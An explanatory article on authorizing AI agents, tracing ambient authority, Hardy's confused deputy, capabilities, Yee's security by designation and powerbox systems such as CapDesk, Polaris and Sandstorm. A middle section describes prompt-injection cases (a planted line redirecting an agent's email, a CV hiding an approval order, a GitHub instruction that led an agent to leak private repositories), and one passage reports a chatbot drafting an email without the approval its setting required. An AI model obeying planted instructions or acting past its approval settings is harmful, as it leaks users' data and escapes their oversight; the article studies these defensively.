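# Authorizing AI agents by human designation instead of standing permission

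## Authority, permission and designation in computer systems

Authorization is the part of computer security that determines what a program may do, such as which files it may read, whom it may email and what it may delete. A person can give a program standing permission by granting access in advance. For example, once someone connects a program to a mailbox, it can keep using the mailbox without any further action from them. Alternatively, the person can wait until the program needs something and then select it, by picking a file from a list or a name from an address book. This is called designation, and a system built around it gives the program access only to what the person picked. Operating system designers have argued about the difference for decades. It has become pressing because people now connect their email, files and payment accounts to AI agents, which are systems in which a language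 model pursues a task by operating other software.

If a person asks an assistant to send the quarterly report to a colleague named Jo, the assistant needs only to read one file and send one message to one address. On most desktop computers, an assistant that can do this can also read the salary spreadsheet, delete the report and write to everyone else in the address book.

### Why a program can do whatever its user can

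Windows, macOS and Linux were all designed around user accounts. Each file has a record (in its general form, an access control list) of which accounts may read or change it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the permissions of the account the program runs under. It doesn't consider which program is asking or why, so if a user may open a salary spreadsheet, the user's mail program, games and AI assistant may open it too.

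Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), used the card game Solitaire to show how much more authority a program can get than it needs. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. But it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules. Phones now restrict what individual apps can access, and desktops have some restrictions too, but a program installed on a desktop in the ordinary way still gets access to most of the user's account.

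This surplus is called ambient authority. A program has it because of whose account it runs in, without anyone having granted it for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the "user" is the program. They compare it to a building with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Similarly, a Unix program asks to open a file by giving its name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program specifying which of its rights it is relying on. This lack of specification is what went wrong in the best-known story in the field, told below.

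### Permission, authority and least authority

The assistant's list of permissions can be a misleading guide to what it can do. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly to the things it can reach, from its authority, which covers every effect it can bring about, directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to read it. Likewise, an administrator who bars the assistant from the salary folder has not cut off its access if the assistant can still send requests to a spreadsheet program that opens the folder for it.

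Current AI products have this gap. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and checked which ones three coding agents could bring about under 13 different settings. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that stops its main agent from editing files with the built-in editor but leaves open the command line, which can also edit files. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode. Google's Gemini CLI has a Plan mode with much the same purpose, but it takes the command line away, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

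The usual remedy is the principle of least authority, under which a program should hold only the authority its present job needs. How much it needs depends on how the program is given its files. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes the copying program two file names as text. The program must open the files itself, and since the user could have named any file, its least authority is still the user's entire file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files first and passes the open files to the copying program. That program then needs access only to those two files, although on ordinary Unix it still runs with the user's full permissions.

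Nobody can specify the least authority an assistant needs until it has a task. On Monday it needs access to the quarterly report and to Jo; on Tuesday it will need something else. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that bolt-on security fails because someone writes the rules separately from the work, without knowing what the work will require, and this becomes known only when a person or a program makes a request.

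### Hardy's confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory, SYSX. A customer running it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler write them to a file named STAT in the directory SYSX. To write there, the compiler needed a right that customers lacked, so the staff gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX, its home directory. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

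A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held a license for SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy spends much of the paper on repairs that do not work. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse only SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse only the name BILL, but that would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The output code was correct when first written, and became wrong when somebody elsewhere granted the license.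 Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed guarding. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. A deputy, in this sense, is any program that manages authority from more than one source. A confused deputy is one that someone has led to use its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it.

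### How a capability joins the name to the right

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file instead of just its name. The compiler uses Tymshare's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and its name alone is not enough to open it.

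Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the underlying property "no designation without authority", and they argue that access control lists can never have it. In a list system, the customer supplies the file's name, but the right to use the file is recorded in a table beside it. The two are combined only when the program makes its request, so one party can supply the name while another unwittingly supplies the right. They acknowledge that programmers can still write bad programs even with keys, and that a deputy that tries every key it holds until one works can still be confused.

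Capabilities are an old idea but remain a niche approach. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that access control lists have long been the widely adopted method, while research on capabilities continues because they make least privilege easier to achieve. According to *SoK* (2026), a comparison of capability operating systems, the field still has no consensus after six decades on what capabilities are for. The term is also confusing because in AI, "capability" usually means what a model is able to do.

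### AI agents, tool calls and prompt injection

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes the loop in which an AI agent runs. Software around the language model sends it the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model answers in text. To send Jo a report, the agent might search the disk for the report, look up Jo's address and send the message.

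Each request to run an operation is a tool call. In the errand, the last call would name the operation "send email" and specify a recipient, subject, body and attachment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the tool call as the right point to decide on authorization, because it is where a plan in words turns into an effect on the world. Many systems decide much earlier. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether anybody had authorized a particular call, with its particular recipient or amount.

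Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter's AI system reading a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve the application. Conventional software can keep data and commands separate, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C doubts that the problem will ever be fully fixed. The newest models resist it far better than their predecessors. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that on a broader test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show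 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed into the chat but worse against those that came in through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for an agent with a mailbox.

An agent that holds its user's full account is like Hardy's compiler. The user has given it authority over the mailbox and the disk, but much of the text that influences what it does comes from people who write to the user. Suppose that, while looking up Jo's address, the agent opens a message in which a stranger has hidden a line saying that Jo now uses a different address and also needs the salary spreadsheet. If the agent acts on that line, the mail service receives a valid request from a valid account. This has already happened with other data. Alhindi recounts an attack in which an agent reading a public GitHub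 repository found a planted instruction to copy material from private repositories into public view. The agent followed the instruction, and was able to because its access token covered all the repositories.

Given two capabilities, the compiler's code would reliably use each for its own purpose, but an AI model might not. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities therefore cannot stop an agent from being fooled, but they do limit what a fooled agent can reach. Alhindi ran agents on seL4, an operating system kernel that allows access only through capabilities, and the share of successful injection attacks on a standard test fell from 48% to 7%. The model was gpt-4o-mini, which is old and easily fooled. A current model would start from a much lower figure, so capabilities would make less difference. The kernel also blocked 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled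 the agent's code outright, a result that depends less on the model.

Alhindi fixed every agent's capabilities before the system started, so they were still standing permissions, though very fine-grained ones. A capability defines what a program may access, but not who chose that target or when.

### Three ways to authorize the same email

With standing permission, the user connects the assistant to the mailbox and the disk once and afterwards only has to ask. This takes the least work, and it is the only arrangement that lets the assistant send Jo a report while the user is asleep. It also leaves only the model's judgment to keep the assistant from obeying the stranger's hidden line and sending out the salary spreadsheet. An operator can narrow the permission with rules. Mellafe Zuvic built a gate that checks each call against values the operator has approved, and it refused a payment to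 an attacker's account that LangChain's default code had carried out. A rule that allows mail only to colleagues would similarly stop the assistant from sending the salaries to the stranger, but it would still let the assistant send them to Jo.

Per-action approval keeps the same access and adds a pause. The assistant composes the message, and the user allows or denies it in a dialog box. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of approval in OpenAI's Codex. Codex could bring about 597 of 599 outcomes in the mode that requires approval and all 599 with full access, while the share it could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. Approval therefore hardly reduces what the system can do, but it requires a second party to approve nearly half of it. This helps if the user reads the box and notices that Jo's address is wrong, though the agent has still chosen the target and the user can only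 veto it.

In the remaining approach, the assistant starts with no access to any file or recipient. The user picks the report from a list and Jo from the address book, and a trusted component outside the assistant (a powerbox, in the usual design) lets the assistant read only that file and write only to that address. Ka-Ping Yee, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, has argued that systems should infer authorization from ordinary acts like these. In standards work on agents, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* likewise states that removing confused deputies requires combining designation with authorization. The stranger's hidden line can still fool the model, and the assistant can still put something false or foolish in the message to Jo, but it cannot open the salary spreadsheet or write to the stranger.

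The drawback is that the user has to do the choosing, which was part of the work the assistant was supposed to take over. Choosing one report and one colleague takes a few seconds. But if the request is to send Jo "the report from last week's thread", someone has to read the mailbox to find out which report that is, and the user hoped the assistant would do that.

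## The argument for reading authorization from acts of designation

In ordinary software, a user who emails a report to Jo has to choose the file and the recipient, even on a computer with no security. Ka-Ping Yee argues that a system can treat those choices as the authorization and require no further permission. *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (Yee, 2002), a conference paper, proposed ten guidelines for secure interfaces, and *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) later presented the general argument.

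Yee argued that security and ease of use conflict only when software can't determine which results the user wants, contrary to the common view that one must be traded for the other. On Yee's account, security restricts operations with bad results, while usability makes operations with good results easier to reach. People reveal a lot about what they want as they work, but most software discards this information and then has to prompt for it in a dialog box.

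Yee doesn't number the steps, but the argument rests on four premises:

1. Ordinary actions in an interface already specify what the user wants done.
2. Designers can move the specifying action into software that the user trusts.
3. The system can grant authority as narrow as what the user specified.
4. The person who specifies something knows why they want it.

If all four hold, what the system allows a program to do can match what the user finds acceptable, without separate security questions.

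### Attemptable and acceptable actions

Yee illustrates the argument with a diagram of everything a program might try to do. The program, such as an application or a browser plug-in, can affect the user's files and contacts only through requests to a platform the user trusts, such as the operating system or the browser. An irregular green region contains the actions the user would accept in the current situation, a red rectangle contains the actions the platform allows, and black dots mark the actions the program attempts. When an assistant is mailing Jo, the green region contains little more than reading the report and sending one message. On an ordinary desktop, the rectangle also includes reading the salary spreadsheet and messaging anyone in the address book.

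The rectangle is too big because a policy written in advance can include only so much detail, and it also has to cover every other use the owner might make of the program.

Security by admonition, Yee's term for warnings and requests for confirmation, leaves the rectangle as it is and uses prompts to catch the dots outside the green region. Every prompt interrupts the user. The interruption may prevent harm if the dot is outside the green region, but if the dot is inside, the prompt is needless and makes people take later prompts less seriously. The user thinks, in Yee's words, "I already told it to do this." The platform has no record of where the green region lies, so its designers can only guess what most users would accept. As a result, some prompts will be needless and some harmful actions will go through without one.

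Security by designation starts by allowing a program very few actions. When the user picks a report in a window that belongs to the platform, that one action tells the program what to work on and gives it access to the report. The set of allowed actions therefore grows along with the set the user finds acceptable. The program still can't access a salary spreadsheet the user hasn't picked, or even request it.

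The two strategies also differ in who acts first. With designation, the user acts first, in the middle of a task, and has the context to know why the program needs the file. An admonition starts with the program, and the user may have no idea why it is requesting access. Most systems mix the two. Launching an application, for example, is designation, because the user doesn't have to grant the program processor time separately after choosing it.

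Today's AI agents rely heavily on admonition. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four of them used frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permission settings covered, and the study found no way to grant approval in advance. Yee's complaint applies to these prompts if the user had already named the exact file and address, but if the agent chose them, the prompt contains information the user didn't have.

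### "How was action X specified?"

Yee turns the argument into a rule for designers. When tempted to ask the user "Is action X acceptable?", a designer should instead ask "How was action X specified?" and trace the action back through any programs that relayed it. If it began with something the user did in an interface, the designer moves that part of the interface out of the program and into the trusted platform. The platform can then pass the program both the user's choice and the authority to act on it.

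Opening a file shows how little may have to change. In 2004, Windows and Mac OS already supplied a standard dialog for choosing files. An application received the chosen file's name from the dialog as text and opened the file using its general right to open anything. Yee proposes making the dialog return a file handle, which is a capability for that one file, and abolishing the general right. An application would start with access only to its own program files and a limited scratch space. Dropping a file's icon onto an application would also send it a handle. The user would see the same dialog, but the application would receive a handle, as `cat` does from the shell, instead of a name, as `cp` does.

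People specify an email recipient by picking a name from an address book or typing an address. The operating system needs a new feature to turn that choice into permission. Yee proposed a mail handle, which lets a program send mail to one address, just as a file handle lets it use one file. A system-wide address book would return mail handles for the names the user picked. Programs would then no longer need network access by default, and a worm on the computer could not mail itself to new victims.

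Email attachments fit the argument well when sent but badly when opened. Attaching a file to a message both selects the file and gives the recipient permission to read it, so the sender doesn't need to grant permission separately. In the early 2000s, worms such as MyDoom, Netsky and Sobig spread when people double-clicked incoming attachments. A double click could open a document or run a program, so someone who meant to read an attachment could instead run it, giving it full access to their user account.

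Yee looked for an action people already take to show that they want to run something new, because asking "Do you really want to start this application?" at every double click would be a poor fix. On a Mac, they usually drag the program into the Applications folder. So a double click inside that folder could launch a program, while a double click anywhere else would only display the item. Yee admits that this distinction is blunt, since a harmful program that the user installed would still run with full access. File and mail handles are supposed to deal with that problem.

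Sometimes the rule changes which action the designer needs the user to authorize. Browsers of the time could prompt the user to accept or reject each cookie, the small record that lets a website recognize a returning visitor. Yee points out that receiving a cookie is harmless and the risk lies in sending it back. People show that they want to return to a site by choosing a bookmark, so Yee would store the cookie in the bookmark. Someone could keep one bookmark for viewing a site anonymously and others for different logins. The browser would no longer need to prompt the user, although Yee concedes that people don't browse this way now.

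A later program from HP Laboratories applied the idea to file sharing. In *Not One Click for Security*, Karp, Stiegler and Close (2009) write that their tool, SCoopFS, authenticates servers, authorizes clients and encrypts files end to end without the user seeing any of it. The ordinary acts of designation in sharing a file supply all the information the security decisions require. This is good evidence for the first premise, but in a favourable case, because sharing a file consists almost entirely of choosing the file and who gets it.

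### Actions that nobody pointed to

Some programs need more access than a user could practically grant by picking files one at a time. A search tool, for example, has to read the whole disk. Yee's solution is to put a Disk Tools folder inside the Applications folder and give any program the user installs there access to the entire disk. A mail client that keeps its own address book would go into a Networking Tools folder and could write to any address. Putting a program in one of these folders is a deliberate act, but it grants standing permission. The exception for mail is a large one, because *The Structure of Authority* identifies the email client as the worst case among the programs ordinary people regularly run. Even with only the authority it needs, an email client holds a dangerous combination of powers, and the user would have to grant some of them, such as access to the outgoing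 mail server, in advance.

Other actions happen when the user isn't doing anything. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a security app that deletes all the text messages on a stolen phone. The owner can't press a button because the thief has the phone. A cycling app that takes a photograph at regular distances has a milder version of the same problem.

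Felt and colleagues tried to find out how common such cases are by sorting 83 smartphone permissions by the best way to grant each one. They used a survey of 3,115 smartphone users to identify the permissions that could do little damage. They judged that a phone could grant 55% automatically, because misuse would be easy to undo or merely annoying. Another 23% suited "trusted UI", meaning pickers, review screens and buttons that belong to the platform. The rest needed a dialog while the app was running (16%) or a warning at installation (6%). Designation could therefore handle about half of the permissions that require a decision by the user. That count is generous because it includes review screens, where the user edits something the app has proposed, such as a calendar entry, which is weaker than choosing it in the first place.

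Popular apps were easier to accommodate than the list of permissions suggests, because they seldom used the awkward ones. Felt and colleagues tried the twenty most popular free iPhone apps and worked out what each would look like under their scheme. The average app would contain 0.60 trusted controls and show 0.25 permission dialogs, and no app would show more than one dialog.

### Designations the platform cannot trust

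Phishing is Yee's example of a designation that comes from the wrong person. A message forged to look like it came from a bank or PayPal links to an imitation site, which in one scam was paypai.com. The link's address determines who receives the password, but the sender wrote that address, and the user only clicked the link. The browser cannot detect whether the user wanted paypal.com or paypai.com. Yee thought the safest remedy was to secure email, so that people could tell whether a message came from a trustworthy source. Until most people used secure email, no act by the user would show which site should receive the password.

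Even when the user makes a choice, the trusted platform may have trouble taking over the part of the screen where they make it. Felt and colleagues found that earlier proposals for guarding the camera would break many popular apps. Augmented-reality apps cover part of the camera's view with their own graphics, so a preview window drawn by the platform doesn't suit them. An app that shows the scene in sepia needs the video before the user presses the shutter. The platform could apply the filter itself, but then the platform's designers would have to anticipate what app developers will want.

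Developers may also avoid a trusted control when they have another option. Android let an app send a text message through the platform's own interface, or directly if the user had accepted a warning at installation. Developers often sent messages directly for reasons unrelated to functionality. Felt and colleagues suggest that some preferred to design their own screens and others didn't know about the platform's interface. They advise against offering two routes to the same permission. Yee's design gives most programs only one route, the trusted dialog, by removing their default access to files and the network.

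The second premise also requires a trusted path, one of Yee's ten guidelines. This is a channel between the user and the system that nobody can fake or corrupt. If a program can draw a convincing copy of the file dialog, or generate the click itself, the system will mistake the program's choice for the user's.

### Controls coarser than the choice

A person may specify something precise to a system that can only grant broad permissions. Yee acknowledges that the available security controls may be too coarse to express what the user wants, or that finer ones may take too much effort to build. On phones, Felt and colleagues had to split some broad permissions before they could find a suitable way to grant each part. For example, a single programming interface for all settings would have to become separate interfaces for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and other settings.

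A file handle gives a program access to one specific file, but it doesn't limit which parts of the program can use that access. *The Structure of Authority* gives the example of a user opening a spreadsheet in Excel under Polaris, an experimental HP system that added designation to existing Windows programs. Excel receives the right to edit that one file and little else. But every module in Excel has the same right, including the code that calculates square roots, and so does any macro in the spreadsheet.

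A grant can also last too long. CapDesk, an experimental desktop that put designation into practice, satisfied all of Yee's guidelines except visibility and revocability, which require that users can easily review the authority they have granted and take it back. Michael and Roesner had the same problem in 2026 with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. After giving it permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could find no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it. A user who chose the folder for one job had in effect granted standing permission for as long as the session remained in the app's history.

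### People who choose wrongly

Users can know why they want something and still make mistakes. A user with two colleagues named Jo can pick the wrong one, and the system will then grant the assistant the right to mail her. Someone can also know why they are clicking but be wrong about what the click does, like the people who opened the worms. Yee's guidelines are meant to address this by requiring that users understand when an action grants access and can see its effect before it happens. This requirement conflicts somewhat with the aim of making security an unnoticed part of ordinary work. The less a file dialog looks like a permission screen, the less likely a user is to realize that the program may keep access to the file afterwards.

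These errors don't refute the fourth premise if we read it as a comparison. Yee needs to claim only that people understand the situation better when they choose a file for their own purposes than when they answer a program's question. That seems right for most everyday tasks.

The argument assumes that the user's purposes are the ones that count. Yee limits it to cases in which everyone the system serves agrees on what behaviour is acceptable, and sets aside conflicts such as the one between music distributors and listeners over copying. Offices have such conflicts too. If an employee deliberately selects the salary spreadsheet and a friend at another company to receive it, the system will have inferred the employee's wishes correctly, but the employer will still object.

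### Why Yee keeps admonition

Yee wants designation wherever it is feasible, but says that admonition is required whenever a user is likely to give a program an ability they don't want it to have. The cause may be a mistake, a harm that no technical measure can prevent, or a control too coarse for the user's purpose. In each case the program can still do things the user doesn't want after the user has chosen, so the only protection left is to inform the user.

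Software can present that information without a dialog box. Microsoft Outlook warned about viruses whenever someone opened an attachment, and offered to open the file or save it to disk. Yee supposed that the user would then open it anyway. People who constantly see such warnings start to ignore them. For phishing, Yee suggested that if a user has never given a name to the site receiving a form, the browser should show what they type in red, with a short label giving the site's real domain. The user can keep typing, and the warning contains a fact about the site, not a judgment of it. Yee accepted that some people would overlook it, but expected it to work better than a prompt on every form.

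Felt and colleagues also propose allowing minor actions without asking the user to choose or showing a warning. If an app changes the phone's wallpaper, for example, the phone can record which app did it and offer to change it back. They would interrupt the user only for actions that are serious, hard to reverse and impossible to build into the user's own task.

### Who specifies the target once an agent has the job

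In all of Yee's examples, a person sits at the interface and makes the choice. The argument therefore has a fifth premise, which hardly needed stating in 2004. It assumes that the person still makes the specific choices after handing over the work.

Yee's question can be applied to the request to send Jo "the report from last week's thread". The user supplied the name Jo and a description of a file, and the model chose the actual file and address after reading messages that other people wrote. If the address came from the stranger's hidden line, the tool call resembles Yee's phishing case, in which the sender supplies the address and the user clicks. Searching for the report also makes the assistant like the search tool that needs access to the whole disk, for which Yee fell back on a broad grant at installation.

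Several designers have tried to fill the gap by inferring what the user would permit. Of the 21 permission systems for agents that Michael and Roesner reviewed, five take no explicit policy from the user and predict one from the context, which typically includes the user's request. The Claude chatbot appeared to do something similar when they tested it with a permission set to "Needs approval". It created an email draft without asking, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what the software did, but the browser's console showed that the software had tagged the call as not requiring approval.

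Yee also wanted systems to infer authorization, but from a choice the user makes in a trusted window, which identifies exactly one file or address. If the user instead describes the task in a sentence, the model has to work out which file and address they meant. *The Structure of Authority* traces much of the insecurity of desktop computers to the assumption that a program perfectly carries out the intent of whoever runs it. A designer who treats an agent's choice of file as the user's own designation makes the same assumption about the agent.

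## The powerbox: a trusted picker that grants only what the user chooses

A powerbox lets the user choose which file a program can access. The confined program starts with almost no access to the user's files, while a trusted picker can reach all of them. When the user chooses a file in the picker, a narrow grant gives the program access to only that file.

A conventional sandbox gives a program a fixed set of permissions at launch, before anyone knows which file the user will want, so the grant has to come while the program is running. *The Structure of Authority* proposes supplying authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case".

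### One file, opened through a powerbox

Suppose someone working in a spreadsheet program clicks File Open to open the quarterly report, which is in the same folder as the salary spreadsheet. On an ordinary desktop, the program could read the folder itself. Under a powerbox it can't, so it sends a request to the picker, which runs separately. The request can describe the kind of file the program needs, but it can't force the user's choice.

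The picker has the user's full access, so it can list everything in the folder, and it draws the list in its own window. The user can see both files, but the spreadsheet program cannot read the list or detect that the salary file exists. When the user clicks the quarterly report, the picker gives the program a capability for that file or equivalent access by other means. If the user closes the picker without choosing, the program gets no access.

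A malicious program can open only the files the user picks, but it can still damage those files. It can also bring up the picker when the user hasn't asked for a file, and a careless click could then give it access to one.

### CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

The powerbox used in later systems comes from CapDesk, the experimental desktop that met most of Yee's guidelines. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, credits Marc Stiegler as its creator and main developer. Stiegler wrote CapDesk in E, a programming language in which every reference to an object is a capability. CapDesk's applications, called caplets, were also written in E. When a user double-clicked a file, chose it in a dialog or dragged it onto a caplet, CapDesk sent the caplet a request that carried both a reference to the file and permission to use it.

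CapDesk ran as an ordinary application on a conventional operating system, and it had to hold all of the user's authority to hand out any part of it. Miller calls it a central point of failure because a flaw in it would expose the user as badly as a flaw in any normal program does. Programs that the user launched outside CapDesk kept full access to the account, and if one of them corrupted the account, CapDesk's protection was worthless. The design relies on developers being able to make one small, powerful component safe more easily than users can vet every program they install.

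The DarpaBrowser, a web browser written as a caplet, was a harder test of the idea. It could render pages with a potentially malicious plug-in, so it had to confine the plug-in while CapDesk confined the browser itself. It could also launch a caplet the user had downloaded, with only the authority the user granted by explicit actions.

In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble carried out a security review of E, CapDesk and the browser, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Miller, they found many vulnerabilities. His summary doesn't give a number or separate design flaws from bugs in the code, so it doesn't show whether the powerbox itself was unsound. The vulnerabilities do count against the bet, because they matter most in software that holds all of the user's authority. Four years later Miller, who had worked on the system, still described the browser as a proof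 of concept and not a practical product.

Part of the difficulty was reusing older code. The developers used a method they called taming on modules written without capabilities in mind. Miller claims only that taming gave them some confidence, in some circumstances, that such a module would stay within its proper authority.

### Polaris on Windows XP

People wanted to run Word and Excel, which weren't caplets. A small group at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories built Polaris, which confined such programs on Windows XP. It changed only how the programs started, not the programs themselves or Windows.

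A user set up each application once. Polaris created a separate Windows account for it with few permissions, and the user named the confined version and chose which file types it should open. One application could have several confined versions, such as one browser for the company's internal network and another for the public internet. The internal browser could then remember passwords, and a malicious public website could not get them from the other account.

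To start, Excel needs access to its own program file, shared libraries and fonts, and a place for temporary files. Polaris granted this access through an "installation endowment", another idea from CapDesk. The endowment was a standing permission, but it covered only what the application needed regardless of which document it was working on. Users granted access to documents by designating them.

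When the user double-clicked the quarterly report, Polaris copied it into a folder that Excel's restricted account could reach. It then started a synchronizer to keep the copy and the original identical, and launched Excel in the restricted account. If the user later clicked File Open inside Excel, Polaris detected the Windows file dialog and replaced it with one from the powerbox, which had access to all the user's files. After the user picked a file, Polaris made that file available to Excel as well. None of this required changes to Excel's code.

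Polaris's developers had two practical reasons for copying the file instead of adding the restricted account to the original's access control list. Word and many other applications create temporary files beside the document they are editing, so they would have needed permission to write to the whole folder. Users also often lack the right to change access lists on network drives.

The copy also made access easier to end. Excel's account never had permission to change the original report, but it had the authority to do so because the synchronizer copied its changes to the original. That authority ended when the synchronizer stopped, so even a crash left no access-list entry to clean up.

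A user with several windows open also had to know which program would receive the file. A macro virus running in Excel could open a file dialog on top of a Word window, and the user might give the virus a file meant for Word. Polaris therefore marked every window of a confined application, including dialogs, by putting the application's name in double angle brackets in the title bar. Windows of unconfined programs had no such mark.

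A virus inside a confined Excel could still ruin the spreadsheet the user was editing. But the restricted account's permissions kept it from reading the user's other files or installing itself in the startup folder. Any changes it made to the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, affected only the restricted account, and the user could undo them by setting up the application again. Windows Vista, then close to release, by contrast guarded the system's files well but did little for the user's own documents, which are what thieves and extortionists want.

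Confinement also let people use some features they had learned to avoid. The standard advice at the time was to disable macros, the small programs embedded in documents, but Miller reports that Polaris users regularly left them on.

### The Polaris pilot

Fifteen people at HP Labs, 10 at other HP sites and some outside the company used the first test version of Polaris from June 2005. The developers reported that most users barely noticed it. One executive used it for several days without trouble before anyone told him it was installed. Several users had viruses run inside confined applications, but the viruses did no harm outside the restricted account. Users who always browsed with a confined browser reported little or no spyware.

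The Polaris pilot was small, had no control group, and was run by the people who built the software. They gave no count of infections on similar machines without Polaris, so the pilot can't show how many infections Polaris prevented. It is better evidence that people could do office work under a powerbox without being bothered by it, since critics of fine-grained access control had expected it to be unusable.

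The executive's experience supports the claim that designation needn't interrupt anyone. It also suggests that the angle brackets in the title bars won't help every user, because someone who doesn't know that Polaris is running won't know what they mean, and so can't use them to notice that the wrong program is asking for a file.

The test version also had a serious security hole. Windows let any program send input events to any other program's window, so a confined program could get an unconfined one to run commands for it. The blog post *Cool Tech At RSA* praised Polaris as simple and promising, but directed readers to a December 2004 mailing-list discussion about the limits of its isolation. The developers closed the hole in the June 2006 beta. The Windows feature they used to do this had bugs, and until they found a workaround, users could copy and paste pictures from confined applications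 but not text. Given the hole, the good results from the first year may be partly because few virus writers would have bothered to attack a system with a few dozen users.

### What Polaris left open

Network access was the largest gap. A confined application could still connect to the internet, so a virus could send a competitor the document the user was editing. The developers thought a custom firewall might solve this but hadn't built one into the beta. This makes leaving macros on look riskier, because a malicious macro in the quarterly report could still send that report anywhere, even though it couldn't reach the salary spreadsheet.

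Linked files were a problem for the powerbox idea itself. A spreadsheet can take figures from a second spreadsheet, so Excel needs both files when the user opens the first, but the user has picked only one. If Polaris granted access to every linked file, whoever wrote the first spreadsheet could link to a salary file and so choose it on the user's behalf. The developers wanted to find a user action that would designate the linked files too. They had a solution in mind, but it wasn't ready for the beta. An AI agent is in much the same position as Excel when it opens a message that refers to another document.

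Some programs didn't work under Polaris. Many games failed because the graphics system Direct3D was incompatible with Polaris's security mechanisms. The encryption program PGP wouldn't run, and some commands in Cygwin, a Unix-style command shell for Windows, changed access lists in ways that conflicted with Polaris.

For these cases, Polaris let users right-click a file and choose "Open" instead of "OpenSafe", which ran the application in the ordinary account with all of the user's permissions. This probably made the pilot tolerable, because nobody lost the use of a program they needed. But a user is most likely to choose "Open" when a document fails to work under confinement, and an attacker can deliberately make a document that fails.

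In 2006, HP had no plans to turn Polaris into a product. The developers were adding users slowly, with four new ones at HP Labs and pilots at George Mason University and the US Navy.

### Sandstorm's picker for web applications

CapDesk and Polaris mostly granted access to files. By 2010, Tyler Close, who helped develop SCoopFS, was working on a powerbox for web browsers that would let a page request the use of permissions that other pages had given the user. Miller (2010), in *Fwd*, circulated Close's announcement, in which Close promised something much lighter than CapDesk's pop-up windows.

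Sandstorm, an open-source platform on which people and companies run their own web applications, built a powerbox to connect applications. It puts each document, chat room or task board in its own container, called a grain. A new grain can reach the network and other grains only through the powerbox. Sandstorm presents the powerbox as a generalization of the browser's file dialog. A web page can't take a file from a visitor's disk, but it can have the browser display the dialog, and it receives only the file the visitor picks.

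The requesting application specifies a type of thing, and the user chooses the particular one. Sandstorm's developer documentation gives the example of an application that needs to add events to a calendar. The application has no information about where the user's calendar is, which program manages it or how many calendars the user has, so it requests any object that works through a given calendar interface. The platform keeps track of all the user's grains and lists the ones that fit. The user chooses which calendar the application should use, without having to answer a separate question about permission.

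The application can't require a particular calendar, so the user can also give it a harmless substitute, such as a fake or restricted one. With an ordinary permission prompt, by contrast, the user usually has to either grant the request or lose the feature.

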